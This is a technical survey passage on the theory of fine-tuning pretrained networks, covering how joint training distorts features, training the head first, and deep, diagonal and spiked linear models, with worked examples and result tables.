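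Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, study the same linear model without assuming that the pretrained features are close to ideal. In their account, how much the features should change depends on the task, from very little if they are nearly right to a lot if they are far off. On that view, Theorem 3.3 describes one end of the range, where any change to the features is harmful.

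If all test inputs lie in the training span, the theorem doesn't apply, and by Proposition 3.6 joint training has the advantage. But test inputs can fall outside the span even without a change of distribution. Kumar and colleagues point out in their slides that the bound also holds for ordinary test data when there are too few training examples to cover every direction. This fits an experiment by Kornblith and colleagues, cited in the paper, in which head-only training sometimes did better with very few examples, but joint training did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

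The factor √σ_min(Σ) makes the bound depend on the direction in which the test data varies least, even if the model makes no error in that direction. If the unused third coordinate of the worked example has a mean square of 0.01 instead of 1, the bound drops from 0.083 to 0.0083, but the true error remains 0.09.

The bound grows with φ and is zero when φ is zero, which happens when the head starts at v⋆ or, less obviously, at −v⋆. In the worked example, the head starts at −0.75, so every prediction initially has the wrong sign. Joint training still moves the head through zero to +0.75, returns the feature to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and ends with no error, because the conserved quantity depends on the head's starting value only through its square.

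With several features, joint training can still spoil good features when φ = 0, because φ measures the head only along v⋆. Suppose the head has the right size along v⋆ but also puts a weight of 1 on a combination of features that the task doesn't use. Then φ is zero and the theorem is vacuous, but the conservation law still prevents the head from ever reaching v⋆. The obvious remedy for a bad start is to fit the head before joint training, which the next section discusses.

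Kumar and colleagues note that their analysis of joint training doesn't need the labels to follow the linear model, but their comparison with head-only training does. With noisy labels, head-only training has some error even when the features are perfect, so the ratio in Theorem 3.5 no longer has to go to zero. In the worked example, suppose the training label is 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, instead of 0.6. The mean squared error over both cases is 0.0156 for head-only training and 0.0204 for joint training, so the ratio is 0.77 instead of 0. When the label is 0.7, joint training does better. More training examples would average out much of this noise for head-only training.

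Training algorithms can also add noise deliberately, to protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion* (2024) studies this kind of training and derives a condition that favours head-only training when the features are good, the head is small and the noise is large. The condition compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, so it doesn't prove which method has the lower error.

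### The conjecture about the smallest angle

The theorem uses the largest principal angle, so it guarantees an error in some direction outside the training span but not in all of them. In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could be used instead. Its cosine is larger, so the bound would be stronger, and they write that it would imply an error in every direction outside the span.

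The conjecture, taken literally, fails when the head starts at zero. Suppose there are five input coordinates and two features, (√(1 − s²), 0, s, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), for a small number s. The only training input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the correct model gives the first feature weight 1 and ignores the second. The second feature lies entirely off-span, so the smallest angle is zero and its cosine is 1. The conjectured bound would therefore stay at a fixed positive level however small s is. Joint training never changes the second feature or its head weight, so the problem reduces to one feature with an off-span part of length s. The final error is about 0.21s, which goes to zero with s.

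A very small random head gives nearly the same result. A larger one doesn't, because the conservation law keeps the second head weight, which should be zero, from falling below its starting size. Some version of the conjecture may therefore hold for heads of ordinary random size, but it would need a measure of misalignment that covers all the head's weights.

The main text of the published version no longer contains the conjecture. In their slides, Kumar and colleagues list tighter lower and upper bounds as future work. The missing upper bound is the larger gap, since the theorem shows that joint training must make some error but doesn't limit its size. Papers that build on the theorem have tended to change the setting rather than tighten the bound. For example, Ren and colleagues relax the assumption about the features, and *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from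 NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to non-linear networks in the kernel regime.

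## What the linear model says about training the head first

If a bad head damages good features, the natural remedy is to train the head first, so that it reaches a good value before the features can change.

### With perfect features, nothing moves

Proposition 3.7 of Kumar and colleagues compares joint training from a random Gaussian head with joint training from a head that was trained first. It assumes that the pretrained features are perfect, so that B₀ equals B⋆ up to a rotation, and that the feature space overlaps both the training span and the off-span directions. Under these assumptions, joint training from the random head has nonzero out-of-distribution error at every moment, while head-first training has zero out-of-distribution error throughout its joint phase.

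The proof takes two steps:

1. The features overlap the whole training span well enough that the training inputs determine every head weight. The head-only loss therefore has a single minimum, and the ideal head reaches it with zero error.
2. Both gradients, 2Bg and 2vgᵀ, contain g, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors. All the errors are zero, so g is zero and neither layer moves.

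When the pretrained features are perfect, joint training after head-only training does no harm because it leaves the model unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this proposition "just a first cut result", and people use the joint phase because their features are imperfect. The paper proves no upper bound on the error for imperfect features. Its lower bound doesn't help either, because with nearly perfect features the fitted head is nearly ideal and the bound shrinks towards zero or below, so the true error could be small or large.

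### With imperfect features, the leftover error moves them

When no head fits the training data exactly, some error remains after the head phase, and g is not zero. The head has reached its best value for the current features, so Bg = 0. At the start of the joint phase, the head therefore doesn't change, and only the features move, at the rate −2vgᵀ. The combined weights move along −g, as in the one-layer model, so off-span predictions don't change at first. They begin to change once the features have moved enough that the old head is no longer the best one.

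The four-coordinate example from the last section, with the feature (0.6, 0.48, 0.64, 0) and a label of 0.6 for each of the first two coordinates, shows the size of the effect. Head-only training misses the two labels by 0.059 and 0.073. The joint phase then changes the first two entries of the feature to 0.546 each, which removes both errors, and the head moves only from 1.098 to 1.100. At (0, 0, 1, 0), where the correct value is 0.7, the prediction goes from 0.702 to 0.704. The total out-of-distribution error is 0.004 for head-first training, compared with 0.094 for head-only training and 0.203 for joint training from a zero head.

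For noise-free labels, a standard argument turns this into the missing upper bound, at least for features close to ideal. Let M be the most that the matrix X stretches any unit vector in the training span, and let s be the least.

1. The fitted head does at least as well on the training data as the ideal head would on the same features, so the leftover error has length ρ ≤ Mε‖w⋆‖.
2. As long as the head is never shorter than h, the gradient has length at least 2hs times the current error. The loss therefore falls so quickly that the weights travel a total distance of at most ρ/(hs).

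In the example this limit is 0.0854, and the weights end 0.0853 from where they started. For a fixed training set, the out-of-distribution error of head-first training goes to zero in proportion to ε, whereas joint training from a random head typically leaves an error that doesn't shrink with ε. Head-first training also fits the training span exactly, which head-only training can't do. But the guarantee weakens as M/s grows, and real data usually varies far more in some directions than in others. The guarantee also shows only that the joint phase can't ruin out-of-distribution predictions when the features are nearly right, not that it improves them.

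Label noise also leaves an error after head-only training, and the joint phase fits it because the gradient looks the same whether the features lack something or the labels are wrong. Suppose the same feature is perfect and the ideal head is 1, so the correct labels are 0.6 and 0.48, but the recorded labels are 0.7 and 0.38. Head-only training gives v = 1.020, with an in-distribution error of 0.016 (for standard Gaussian inputs in the training span). The joint phase then changes the feature to fit the wrong labels, which raises the error to 0.141.

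### Stopping the head phase partway

Head-only training can stop before the head converges. In the two-dimensional worked example, with feature (0.8, 0.6) and training input (1, 0) labelled 0.6, the head converges to 0.75. If head-only training stops at v₀ and joint training begins, v² − b₁² stays at v₀² − 0.64, and training ends where vb₁ = 0.6.

| Head at the start of joint training | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) |
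|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 0.614 | 0.977 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.909 | 0.396 |
| 0.7 | 0.728 | 0.824 | 0.437 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.450 |

If the pretrained feature is perfect, the correct value at (0, 1) is 0.45, and more head training always helps. Most of the gain comes late, because the conserved quantity depends on the square of v₀. The first third of the head's movement toward its target removes 9% of the off-span error, the second third 31% and the last third 60%. The last third is also the slowest, because the gradient shrinks as the head nears its target. A short head phase may therefore protect less against off-span error than one would expect from its training accuracy.

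If the feature is wrong, the best point to stop training the head alone can be anywhere. With a correct value of 0.396, stopping at 0.5 gives the right answer, and with 0.36 or less it is best to skip the head phase. All five models fit the training example exactly, so the training data gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Energy and direction

Ren and colleagues argued for stopping head training early, because a fully fitted head leaves the features almost fixed even when the task requires them to change. Ren (2025) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, that the head phase influences the later features only through the head's value when joint training begins. If both phases use the same data, joint training starts at the head's final training accuracy.

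Their analysis splits one step of joint training into three factors. The change in the features of one input is an average, over all training examples, of

kernel × direction × energy.

The kernel measures how strongly a weight update on one example changes the features of another. The direction is the gradient of the output with respect to the features. The energy is the gap between the label and the current prediction. In the linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, the direction is the head v, and the formula is dB/dt = −2vgᵀ applied to an input. The three names become useful in a deep network, where Ren and colleagues assume that the kernel changes slowly. They found that a pretrained network's kernel changed much more slowly than a randomly initialised one's.

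Their Proposition 1 bounds the average distance the features move by a constant times the average energy at the start of joint training. A longer head phase lowers this energy and therefore the bound. The proof assumes a constant kernel, a linear head of bounded size and a prediction gap that keeps shrinking. The constant in the bound also grows with the number of joint training passes. The result supports the intuition but can't be used to predict how far the features will move.

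Energy alone does not account for the effect of a random head. A random head changes a lot in the first steps of joint training, so the direction factor changes too and pushes the features first one way and then another. Ren and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned handwritten digits and then adapted to rotated and zoomed versions of three of them. They trained seven copies, each with a different amount of head-only training before joint training, and paired every head with every feature map to make 49 models. Heads from other copies worked badly on feature maps from copies with little or no head-only training, but the heads were nearly interchangeable among copies with more of it.

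Proposition 2 makes a finer claim about the overparameterised linear model. As the head's initial predictions q₀ on the training inputs go from the labels Y down to zero, the features move further and further from where they started. Their overlap with the old features (the dot product) first rises and then falls, with its peak at q₀ = Y/2. Their length usually peaks later, somewhere between Y/2 and zero. Ren's thesis turns this into three regimes:

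- **Tiny adaptation** stretches the features slightly along their old direction.
- **Mild adaptation** stretches them further and begins to turn them.
- **Strong adaptation** turns them a lot, and their length starts to fall.

The proposition relies on a kernel-regime approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights around their starting values. This is an odd choice for studying large feature changes, and it fails in the worked example when the head starts at zero. The approximation predicts that the feature won't move, because its gradient is initially zero, but in the exact solution b₁ goes from 0.8 to 1.0, the largest change in the table. Both the feature's length and its overlap with the old feature peak at a zero head, not at the halfway point. The derivation also uses the head's term, XB₀ᵀB₀Xᵀ, where it should use the feature map's term, ‖v₀‖²XXᵀ.

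The exact locations of the peaks are therefore not very reliable. The broad pattern is better supported, because Ren and colleagues also observed it in image and molecule networks, although it was hard to see with some kinds of pretraining that use no labels.

### Does a shorter head phase help in practice?

Ren and colleagues trained the head for 0 to 200 passes before training the whole network, and used validation data to choose the best number of passes. The next table gives some of their test accuracies, in percent, on data from the same source as the training data. MoCo is a pretraining method that uses no labels.

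| Task and pretraining | Head accuracy after 200 passes (training data) | No head phase | 200 passes | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MoCo on ImageNet | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Flowers, labelled ImageNet | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Flowers, labelled CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| STL, MoCo on ImageNet | 91.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| STL, labelled ImageNet | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
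| STL, labelled CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| Tox21 (molecules) | 79.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 |

Training the head first for 200 passes did worse than skipping that phase in six of the ten reported combinations. The biggest loss came with features pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose ten broad categories are poor preparation for telling 102 kinds of flower apart. The linear model also gives no reason to protect the features in this case.

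The best length for the head phase beat both extremes in all ten combinations, though a search that includes both extremes is unlikely to do worse than either. The gain over the better extreme was under one percentage point in seven of the ten. On Flowers with labelled ImageNet pretraining, it was 0.6 points, or about 13 of the 2,040 test pictures. The results therefore support tuning the length more strongly than they support any particular length. In another experiment in the thesis, a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to STL often did best when the head phase stopped at about 85% training accuracy.

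Other experiments changed the energy without changing the length of the head phase. One used label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% for the correct class with 90% plus an equal share of the remaining 10% for every class. Smoothing only during the head phase leaves a gap for the joint phase to close. With labelled ImageNet pretraining, it raised validation accuracy on STL from 97.6% to 97.9%, and the features moved further. Smoothing only during the joint phase moved them further still but lowered accuracy to 97.0%. The sign of the leftover error therefore matters as well as its size, because in this order the head phase makes the model more confident than the smoothed labels of the joint phase, and the leftover error pushes the features the opposite way.

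A larger head can reduce the energy when a linear one can't fit the data. On a set of sketches, a two-layer head raised the head phase's training accuracy from 78% to 95% and final accuracy from 61.5% to 63.8%. Resetting the last block of the pretrained network and treating it as part of the head raised final accuracy further, to 65.7%. The gain was larger on quick line drawings, which look least like photographs, where resetting three blocks raised accuracy from 59.7% to 68.1%. The linear model has only one pretrained layer, so it can't predict which layers to keep.

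These results are consistent with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which concerns nearly ideal features and test data outside the span of the training data. Ren and colleagues varied feature quality and tested in-distribution. Neither paper gives a way to tell beforehand how good the features are for a new task, and Ren and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Three remedies compared

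A third remedy is to train the head and the features together, with a higher learning rate for the head. Ren and colleagues expect this to shorten the period of erratic directions and let the features adapt at low energy. In the limit of an infinitely fast head, Bg = 0 throughout, so BBᵀ never changes. The features then keep their lengths and the angles between them, and can only rotate together. Boursier and Flammarion prove that each unit's incoming weights also keep their length in their two-layer ReLU network.

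The next table gives the predictions at the off-span input (0, 0, 1, 0) after applying the remedies to the feature (0.6, 0.48, 0.64, 0) with two sets of labels. The feature nearly fits the first set and fits the second badly.

| Method | Labels 0.6 and 0.6 | Labels 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only training | 0.702 | 0.650 |
| Joint training from a zero head | 0.497 | 0.553 |
| Half-trained head, then joint training | 0.542 | 0.589 |
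| Fully trained head, then joint training | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| Joint training, head 10 times faster | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Joint training, head infinitely faster | 0.707 | 0.833 |

When the feature nearly fits the labels, a fully trained head and an infinitely fast one both stay within 0.005 of head-only training. A half-trained head ends up farther away, and a head that is only ten times faster falls in between.

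With the second set of labels, the remedies disagree by much more, and each is right under a different assumption about what pretraining got wrong:

- **A fully trained head** limits the damage when the feature is roughly right off-span relative to the head that best fits the training data. If the correct value is 0.65, it is off by 0.064 and the infinitely fast head by 0.183.
- **A half-trained head** does best when the feature overstates the off-span weight. It lets the feature grow along the training directions, so a smaller head suffices and the off-span prediction shrinks.
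- **An infinitely fast head** does best when the off-span part of the feature is right and the part inside the training span has the right length but the wrong direction. The correct value is then 0.833. The fast head finds it exactly, while head-first training ends 14% too low.

The last case resembles the setting of Boursier and Flammarion, in which pretraining has learned every feature but one. A head fitted before the missing feature forms gives the old features the wrong weights, because it uses them to compensate for the missing one. A fast head keeps correcting those weights as the new feature forms, and in their analysis it recovers the correct model, while head-first training doesn't reach zero test error.

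In the linear model with noise-free labels, every method in the table except head-only training fits the whole training span exactly, so these methods would all score the same on validation data from the training distribution. Choosing between them requires labelled examples from outside the span or some knowledge of where the pretrained features are wrong.

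## Other linear models and what they change

Kumar and colleagues' model has two layers, takes the pretrained features as given, treats all directions of the input space alike and gives every feature length 1. Other researchers have kept the model linear and changed these choices one at a time. Shachaf and colleagues add layers to study how depth affects what fine-tuning retains of the old task. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, train the features on a limited dataset and ask when the result is worse than starting from scratch. Anguita and colleagues give each input its own weights to study when a network can pick out a few useful features from many. Dominé and colleagues make one layer larger than the other and study which one ends up holding what the network learned in pretraining.

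In most of these models, training picks the exact fit that minimizes some quantity. In the one-layer model, that quantity is the distance from the starting weights, while other models minimize different quantities.

### More layers

Shachaf and colleagues study a network that multiplies the input by L weight matrices in turn and keeps its old output layer. As before, w₀ stands for the combined weights that solve the old task and w⋆ for those that solve the new one. The analysis assumes that the layers were balanced before pretraining, which means that the conserved matrix of every neighbouring pair was zero. Very small random starting weights come close to this. Fine-tuning then ends at

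w∞ = (the part of w⋆ in S) + r · (the off-span part of w₀), where r = (‖w∞‖ / ‖w₀‖)^((L−1)/L).

With one layer, r is 1, and training again finds the fit nearest the starting weights. With more layers, the part of the first layer outside the span of the training inputs still never changes, but the later layers multiply it. If the new task needs larger outputs, all L layers grow by the same factor because they stay balanced, and r is the combined growth of the L − 1 later layers.

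In the worked example, the pretrained weights are w₀ = (0.8, 0.6) and the correct new weights are (0.6, 0.45). The only training input is (1, 0), with label 0.6. The correct value at (0, 1) is 0.45.

| Layers | r | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.783 | 0.470 |
| Infinitely many | 0.750 | 0.450 |

The second row is the same as training one feature jointly with a head that starts at 1 (the old head's value) instead of 0.

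In the limit of infinite depth, r is the length of the in-span part of w⋆ divided by that of w₀. A very deep linear network therefore takes the change in the task's scale on the training data and applies it everywhere else. If the new task is the old one multiplied by a positive number, Shachaf and colleagues prove that this gives zero test error after a single training example. But if the correct weights were (0.6, 0.6), the one-layer model would be exactly right and the infinitely deep one would be wrong, still predicting 0.45.

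For standard Gaussian inputs, the error bound for the deep network depends on the angle between the two tasks' weight vectors and the length of the new task's vector, but not on the length of the old one's. These are upper bounds without matching lower bounds. Simulations showed the same pattern at modest depth. When the new task was a scaled and slightly noisy copy of the old one, depth made no difference at a scale near 1 and helped more as the scale grew. In a seven-layer network, lengthening the new task's weight vector hurt performance much more than lengthening the old one's.

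Their most striking result is that freezing the first layer after pretraining, or any number of layers starting with the first, limits the fine-tuned network to computing c · w₀ᵀx for some number c. However much new data it gets, it can only rescale the function it learned in pretraining.

The two-layer case shows why. The network has one output, so its last layer is a single vector of weights. Balance requires the first layer times its own transpose to equal the outer product of that vector with itself, which has rank one. Every pretrained feature is therefore a multiple of w₀ᵀx. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the cosine of the angle between the tasks is 0.5, the best possible c leaves 75% of the target's variance unexplained.

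In their simulation of a two-layer network, the frozen model's test error stayed flat as the number of examples grew. The starting weights were small but not exactly balanced, so the features were not all exact copies, but they were close enough that fitting the second layer was very slow. The suggested remedies are larger weights before pretraining or several pretraining tasks.

This result and the case for head-only training seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Kumar and colleagues assume k perpendicular features, each carrying different information. Pretraining on a single output from tiny weights produces one feature repeated many times. Head-only training can only combine the features that pretraining produced, so their variety limits how well it can do.

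### Scarce pretraining data

Lauditi and colleagues get their features by training a very wide two-layer linear network on a source task with gradient flow. They then freeze the features and train a new head on the target task. They call this second step fine-tuning, although it trains only the head. Because the network has more features than inputs, the head alone can fit any linear target exactly, unlike the 100-feature head of Kumar and colleagues.

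With unlimited source data, pretraining leaves the features with

BᵀB = I + χuuᵀ,

up to a constant factor, where u is a vector of length 1 along the source task's weights. The number χ is the strength of the spike. It equals √(1 + γ₁²) − 1, where γ₁ sets how strongly the network learns features during pretraining. Fitting a head from zero on these features picks the exact fit w with the lowest value of wᵀ(I + χuuᵀ)⁻¹w. A weight along u costs 1 + χ times less than the same weight in any other direction.

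Let α be the cosine of the angle between the source and target tasks, and let ν₂ be the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For random Gaussian inputs, the test loss as a fraction of the loss from predicting zero is

(1 − ν₂) · [1 − 2χα²ν₂/(1 + χν₂) + χ²α²ν₂²/(1 + χν₂)²].

When the tasks have the same direction, α is 1 and the formula simplifies to (1 − ν₂)/(1 + χν₂)². With half as many examples as dimensions and χ = 1, the loss is 0.5/1.5² ≈ 0.22, compared with 0.50 for training from scratch.

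The gain comes from off-span directions. The training data determines the in-span part of the weights in both cases, and a model trained from scratch has zero off-span weight. The pretrained features bias the fit toward weight along u, which also has an off-span part. The next table gives the loss at ν₂ = 0.5 for other cases.

| Cosine between tasks | χ = 0 (from scratch) | χ = 1 | χ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
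| 1 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With plentiful source data, a spike never hurts in this model. At worst it points in a useless direction, and the head ignores it.

Suppose instead that the number of source examples is only a fraction ν₁ of the number of dimensions. Pretraining then learns only the part of the source task that its examples cover. The direction it finds is √ν₁ parts source task and √(1 − ν₁) parts noise, where the noise depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. Lauditi and colleagues then consider extremely strong feature learning, in which the features collapse onto this single direction. A new head can learn only one number, and if the target has no overlap with the noise, the loss is

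1 − ν₁α².

More target data doesn't reduce the pretrained model's loss. Training from scratch has a loss of 1 − ν₂, so pretraining is harmful once ν₂ exceeds ν₁α². For example, with ν₁ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the pretrained model has a loss of 0.68, and training from scratch does better once the number of target examples exceeds 32% of the number of dimensions. With enough source data to cover every direction, the threshold rises to 64%. So scarce source data makes harm more likely, but collapsed features can do harm even when source data is plentiful. The frozen layer of Shachaf and colleagues fails in the same way.

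For weaker feature learning, Lauditi and colleagues describe the features with coefficients for the source direction (c₂), the noise (c₃) and the mixture of the two (c₁). They leave these coefficients as unknown constants, and for some values their curves show that pretraining does harm when target data is plentiful and the target overlaps slightly with the noise.

If both layers start with random weights of equal variance and the network is very wide, the conservation law makes BᵀB equal to the matrix square root of I + ssᵀ, where s is the list of source weights that pretraining learned, up to scale. This matrix has a single spike along s, so c₁² = c₂c₃. With this constraint, the loss never exceeds 1 − ν₂ if the labels have no noise and the head trains to convergence. Without label noise, harm at moderate strength would therefore have to come from stopping early. The head learns 1 + χ times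 faster along the spike than elsewhere, so when the spike is strong, a head that stops after fitting that direction behaves as if the features had collapsed.

A ReLU network trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories also showed this dependence on target data. Stronger feature learning in pretraining lowered its loss when there were few target examples, and the advantage shrank as their number grew.

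### Why dense networks can't prefer a few features

The networks so far are dense, meaning that every input connects to every feature. In a dense network with one output, the kernel and feature-learning regimes do not differ when training starts from scratch.

Recall how the combined weights move at equal learning rates:

dw/dt = −2(‖v‖²g + BᵀBg),

where g is the sum of training inputs weighted by their errors. In the kernel regime, B is a large random matrix and BᵀB stays close to a multiple of the identity. The weights move along −g, so they stay in S and end at the shortest exact fit. In the feature-learning regime the weights start tiny, and B soon becomes a rank-one matrix along w. Now BᵀBg points along w itself, which already lies in S. The weights again stay in S and end at the shortest exact fit. The route and the speed differ, but the final model is the same.

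Symmetry gives a more general reason. A dense network with random starting weights has no preferred input direction, so its penalty on w can depend only on the length of w. Any penalty that grows with length gives the same solution.

Pretraining partly breaks the symmetry, which is why the size of the head mattered so much in the worked example. But if the k pretrained features are perpendicular and have equal length, and the new head starts at zero, rotating the features among themselves changes nothing. How hard a task is to learn can then depend on whether it lies in the space the features span, but not on whether it uses one feature or an equal mixture of all of them.

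A diagonal network removes this symmetry. Each input coordinate has its own feature weight and its own head weight, and the coordinate's coefficient is their product. The penalty becomes a sum over coordinates, and its shape depends on the size of the starting weights. For the training example from the first section, with input (1, 2) and label 1, a diagonal network with large starting weights ends near (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of any solution that fits the example. With tiny starting weights, it ends near (0, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. At (2, −1), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts −0.5. The second solution is sparse, meaning that it uses few coordinates, and it is the better guess when the true task also depends on few coordinates.

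### Sparse tasks and the size of the new head

Anguita and colleagues derive the penalty for a diagonal network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. Each coordinate has a positive and a negative copy of its weights, so the network can start with a prediction of zero without stalling. Two numbers describe the start of pretraining: c, the overall size of the weights, and λ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the feature weights are larger than the head weights. Gradient flow conserves both.

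After pretraining, every head weight is set to a new value γ. The two copies of each feature weight are replaced by their sum, which brings the prediction back to zero. This is the diagonal version of attaching a new head. Joint training then picks the exact fit with the lowest total of q(β_d; k_d) over all coordinates d, where β_d is the new coefficient and

q(z; k) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)]

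√k_d = 2c(1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (p_d/c)²)) + γ².

Here p_d is the coefficient that pretraining learned for coordinate d. Pretraining influences fine-tuning only through k_d. If z is much smaller than √k, the penalty is about z²/(2√k). If z is much larger, the penalty grows almost in proportion to z. A large k therefore makes the penalty small and quadratic, which encourages spreading weight over many coordinates, while a small k makes it large and nearly linear, which encourages using few.

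The size of the new head matters because γ enters every k_d equally, and a large γ outweighs the part that depends on pretraining. With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, √k is 2.02 for a coordinate with pretrained coefficient 1 and 0.04 for one that pretraining left at zero, so the penalty on a tiny weight is about 50 times smaller on the pretrained coordinate. The gap is smaller for larger weights, as the table shows.

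| New head γ | Cost ratio, tiny weight | Cost ratio, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The table uses 2γ² where the paper's printed formula has γ², because its derivation leads to 2γ². The printed formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 at γ = 2. With either formula, a new head of that size removes almost all the benefit of pretraining, even though the pretrained feature weights are still there.

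Anguita and colleagues group the possible behaviours into four regimes. They compared the regimes on three kinds of sparse task, and the last column shows where each did best.

| Regime | When it arises | Approximate cost | Best when the new task uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Feature learning that ignores pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | sum of \|β\| | new features only |
| II. Kernel regime that uses pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | sum of β²/\|p\| | all the pretrained features |
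| III. Kernel regime that ignores pretraining | c or γ very large | sum of β² | none of the three |
| IV. Feature learning that uses pretraining | in between | in between | a few of the pretrained features |

No setting gives the full benefit of both sparsity and pretraining. The exponent with which the penalty grows as the new weight grows measures sparsity, from 1 (sparse) to 2 (not sparse). The exponent with which the penalty changes as the pretrained coefficient grows measures the influence of pretraining, from 0 (no influence) to −1 (full influence). Anguita and colleagues prove that the two exponents always sum to between 1 and 2, so the ideal pair of 1 and −1 is impossible. For instance, when c is tiny, γ is 0 and the new weight equals the old one, the exponents are 1.89 and −0.89 at λ = 0, and 1.43 and −0.43 at λ = −0.9. This is because a coordinate has a low penalty only if its feature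 weight is large, and a large feature weight puts it in the quadratic part of the penalty.

They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, to turn costs into test errors, and checked the predictions by training diagonal networks. In these tests, the pretraining task used 10% of the coordinates. Lowering λ increased the test error when the new task used all of those coordinates and reduced it when the new task used only a tenth of them. When there was too little pretraining data to learn the old task perfectly, lowering λ could help even with full overlap, because it let the network correct what it had learned badly.

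The recipe was also tried on real networks. A ResNet-18 learned 98 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then learned to tell the other two apart. The experiment covered fifty random choices of those two categories.

- Shrinking the early layers before pretraining, the counterpart of a negative λ, improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although neighbouring scales did not always rank in the expected order.
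- Enlarging all the weights made it worse.
- Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of examples.

The first effect also appeared with house-number pictures as the new task, with the Adam optimiser and with a 60/40 split of the categories, though it was slightly weaker with Adam. After fine-tuning, the last layer's features used fewer dimensions than before, and the pretrained features had already used nearly all of these, as expected in regime IV.

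A small Transformer gave similar results. It first learned modular multiplication and addition for three moduli (33, 145 and 194) and was then fine-tuned on nine, some of them new. Over 25 random starts, a smaller initial embedding layer generally lowered the error. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the original three were noticeably harder.

These checks support the direction of the effects more than the explanation. Anguita and colleagues did not control how sparse the new tasks were or how much they overlapped with the old one, the two quantities that determine the regime in the theory. ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. This largely cancels the effect of the size of a layer's weights on the output, but their size still affects how fast their direction changes during training. Weight size therefore plays a somewhat different role than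 in the diagonal network.

### Keeping the old predictor

Resetting the prediction to zero discards the signs that pretraining learned. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion) starts from the old predictor instead. This corresponds to continuing with the old head. In the limit where the two layers are perfectly balanced, the leading part of the cost is simple:

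- A coordinate that pretraining did not use costs |β|.
- A coordinate that pretraining used costs nothing if its sign stays the same, whatever its size.
- A coordinate whose sign flips costs 2|β|.

Here the sign of the old coefficient matters but not its size, whereas in the model of Anguita and colleagues the size matters but not the sign.

The saving in data follows from the free coordinates. Let the new task use s of the d coordinates. Let m be the number of these that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f₀ the number of coordinates that pretraining used but the new task doesn't need. If the labels have no noise and the inputs are Gaussian, the network recovers the correct weights from a number of examples proportional to

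s + f₀ + m · log d.

Without pretraining, m equals s, and with d = 10,000 and s = 100 the theorem's expression equals 1,021. If pretraining found 95 of the 100 coordinates with the correct signs and no false ones, the expression would equal 146. If ten of those 95 had the wrong sign, it would equal 238. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front, so only the ratios between these values are informative.

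If the labels are noisy, training has to stop before it fits the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that, in this case, training picks up all the missing coordinates before it adds any new false one, and that a rule based on the size of the gradient can find a good moment to stop. This result needs more examples, but they believe the extra terms, m² and m·f₀, are an artefact of the proof. The guarantee also requires the true coefficients to be of similar size and the noise to be moderate.

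False coordinates from pretraining can survive because the cost function doesn't penalise them. A regression with an explicit penalty that is smaller on the pretrained coordinates removes them. It doesn't depend on the signs, so it also gains nothing when they are correct. Neither method needs fewer examples in every case.

### Shifting size between the layers

Dominé and colleagues calculate exactly how both layers of a network with many outputs change during training. They assume that the conserved matrix is a multiple λ of the identity and that the inputs are whitened, meaning that the training inputs vary equally in all directions. Their λ is positive when the output layer is the larger one, which is the opposite of the sign used by Anguita and colleagues.

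After training, the larger layer is close to a plain copy of its input, and the smaller layer holds the structure of the task. This matters when someone removes the output layer. Dominé and colleagues trained networks to list the properties of living things in a hierarchy of plants and animals. They then did head-only training, in which they froze the network, added one new output ("eats worms") with small random weights, and trained it on a single example, the goldfish. For any other item, the new output is the dot product of that item's features with the goldfish's features, divided by the squared length of the goldfish's features.

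With a large positive λ, the networks extended the new property to other fish and, less strongly, to birds, but not to plants. With a negative λ, they learned it for the goldfish alone. This follows from the exact solution, in which a distinction with strength s in the task has squared strength √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the feature layer. For a broad distinction with strength 2 and a finer one with strength 1, the ratio of these squared strengths is 2 at λ = 0, 3.9 at λ = 10, and 1.03 at λ = −10. At λ = −10, the features therefore hardly distinguish a fish from a plant, and the knowledge of which items are similar was in the old output layer.

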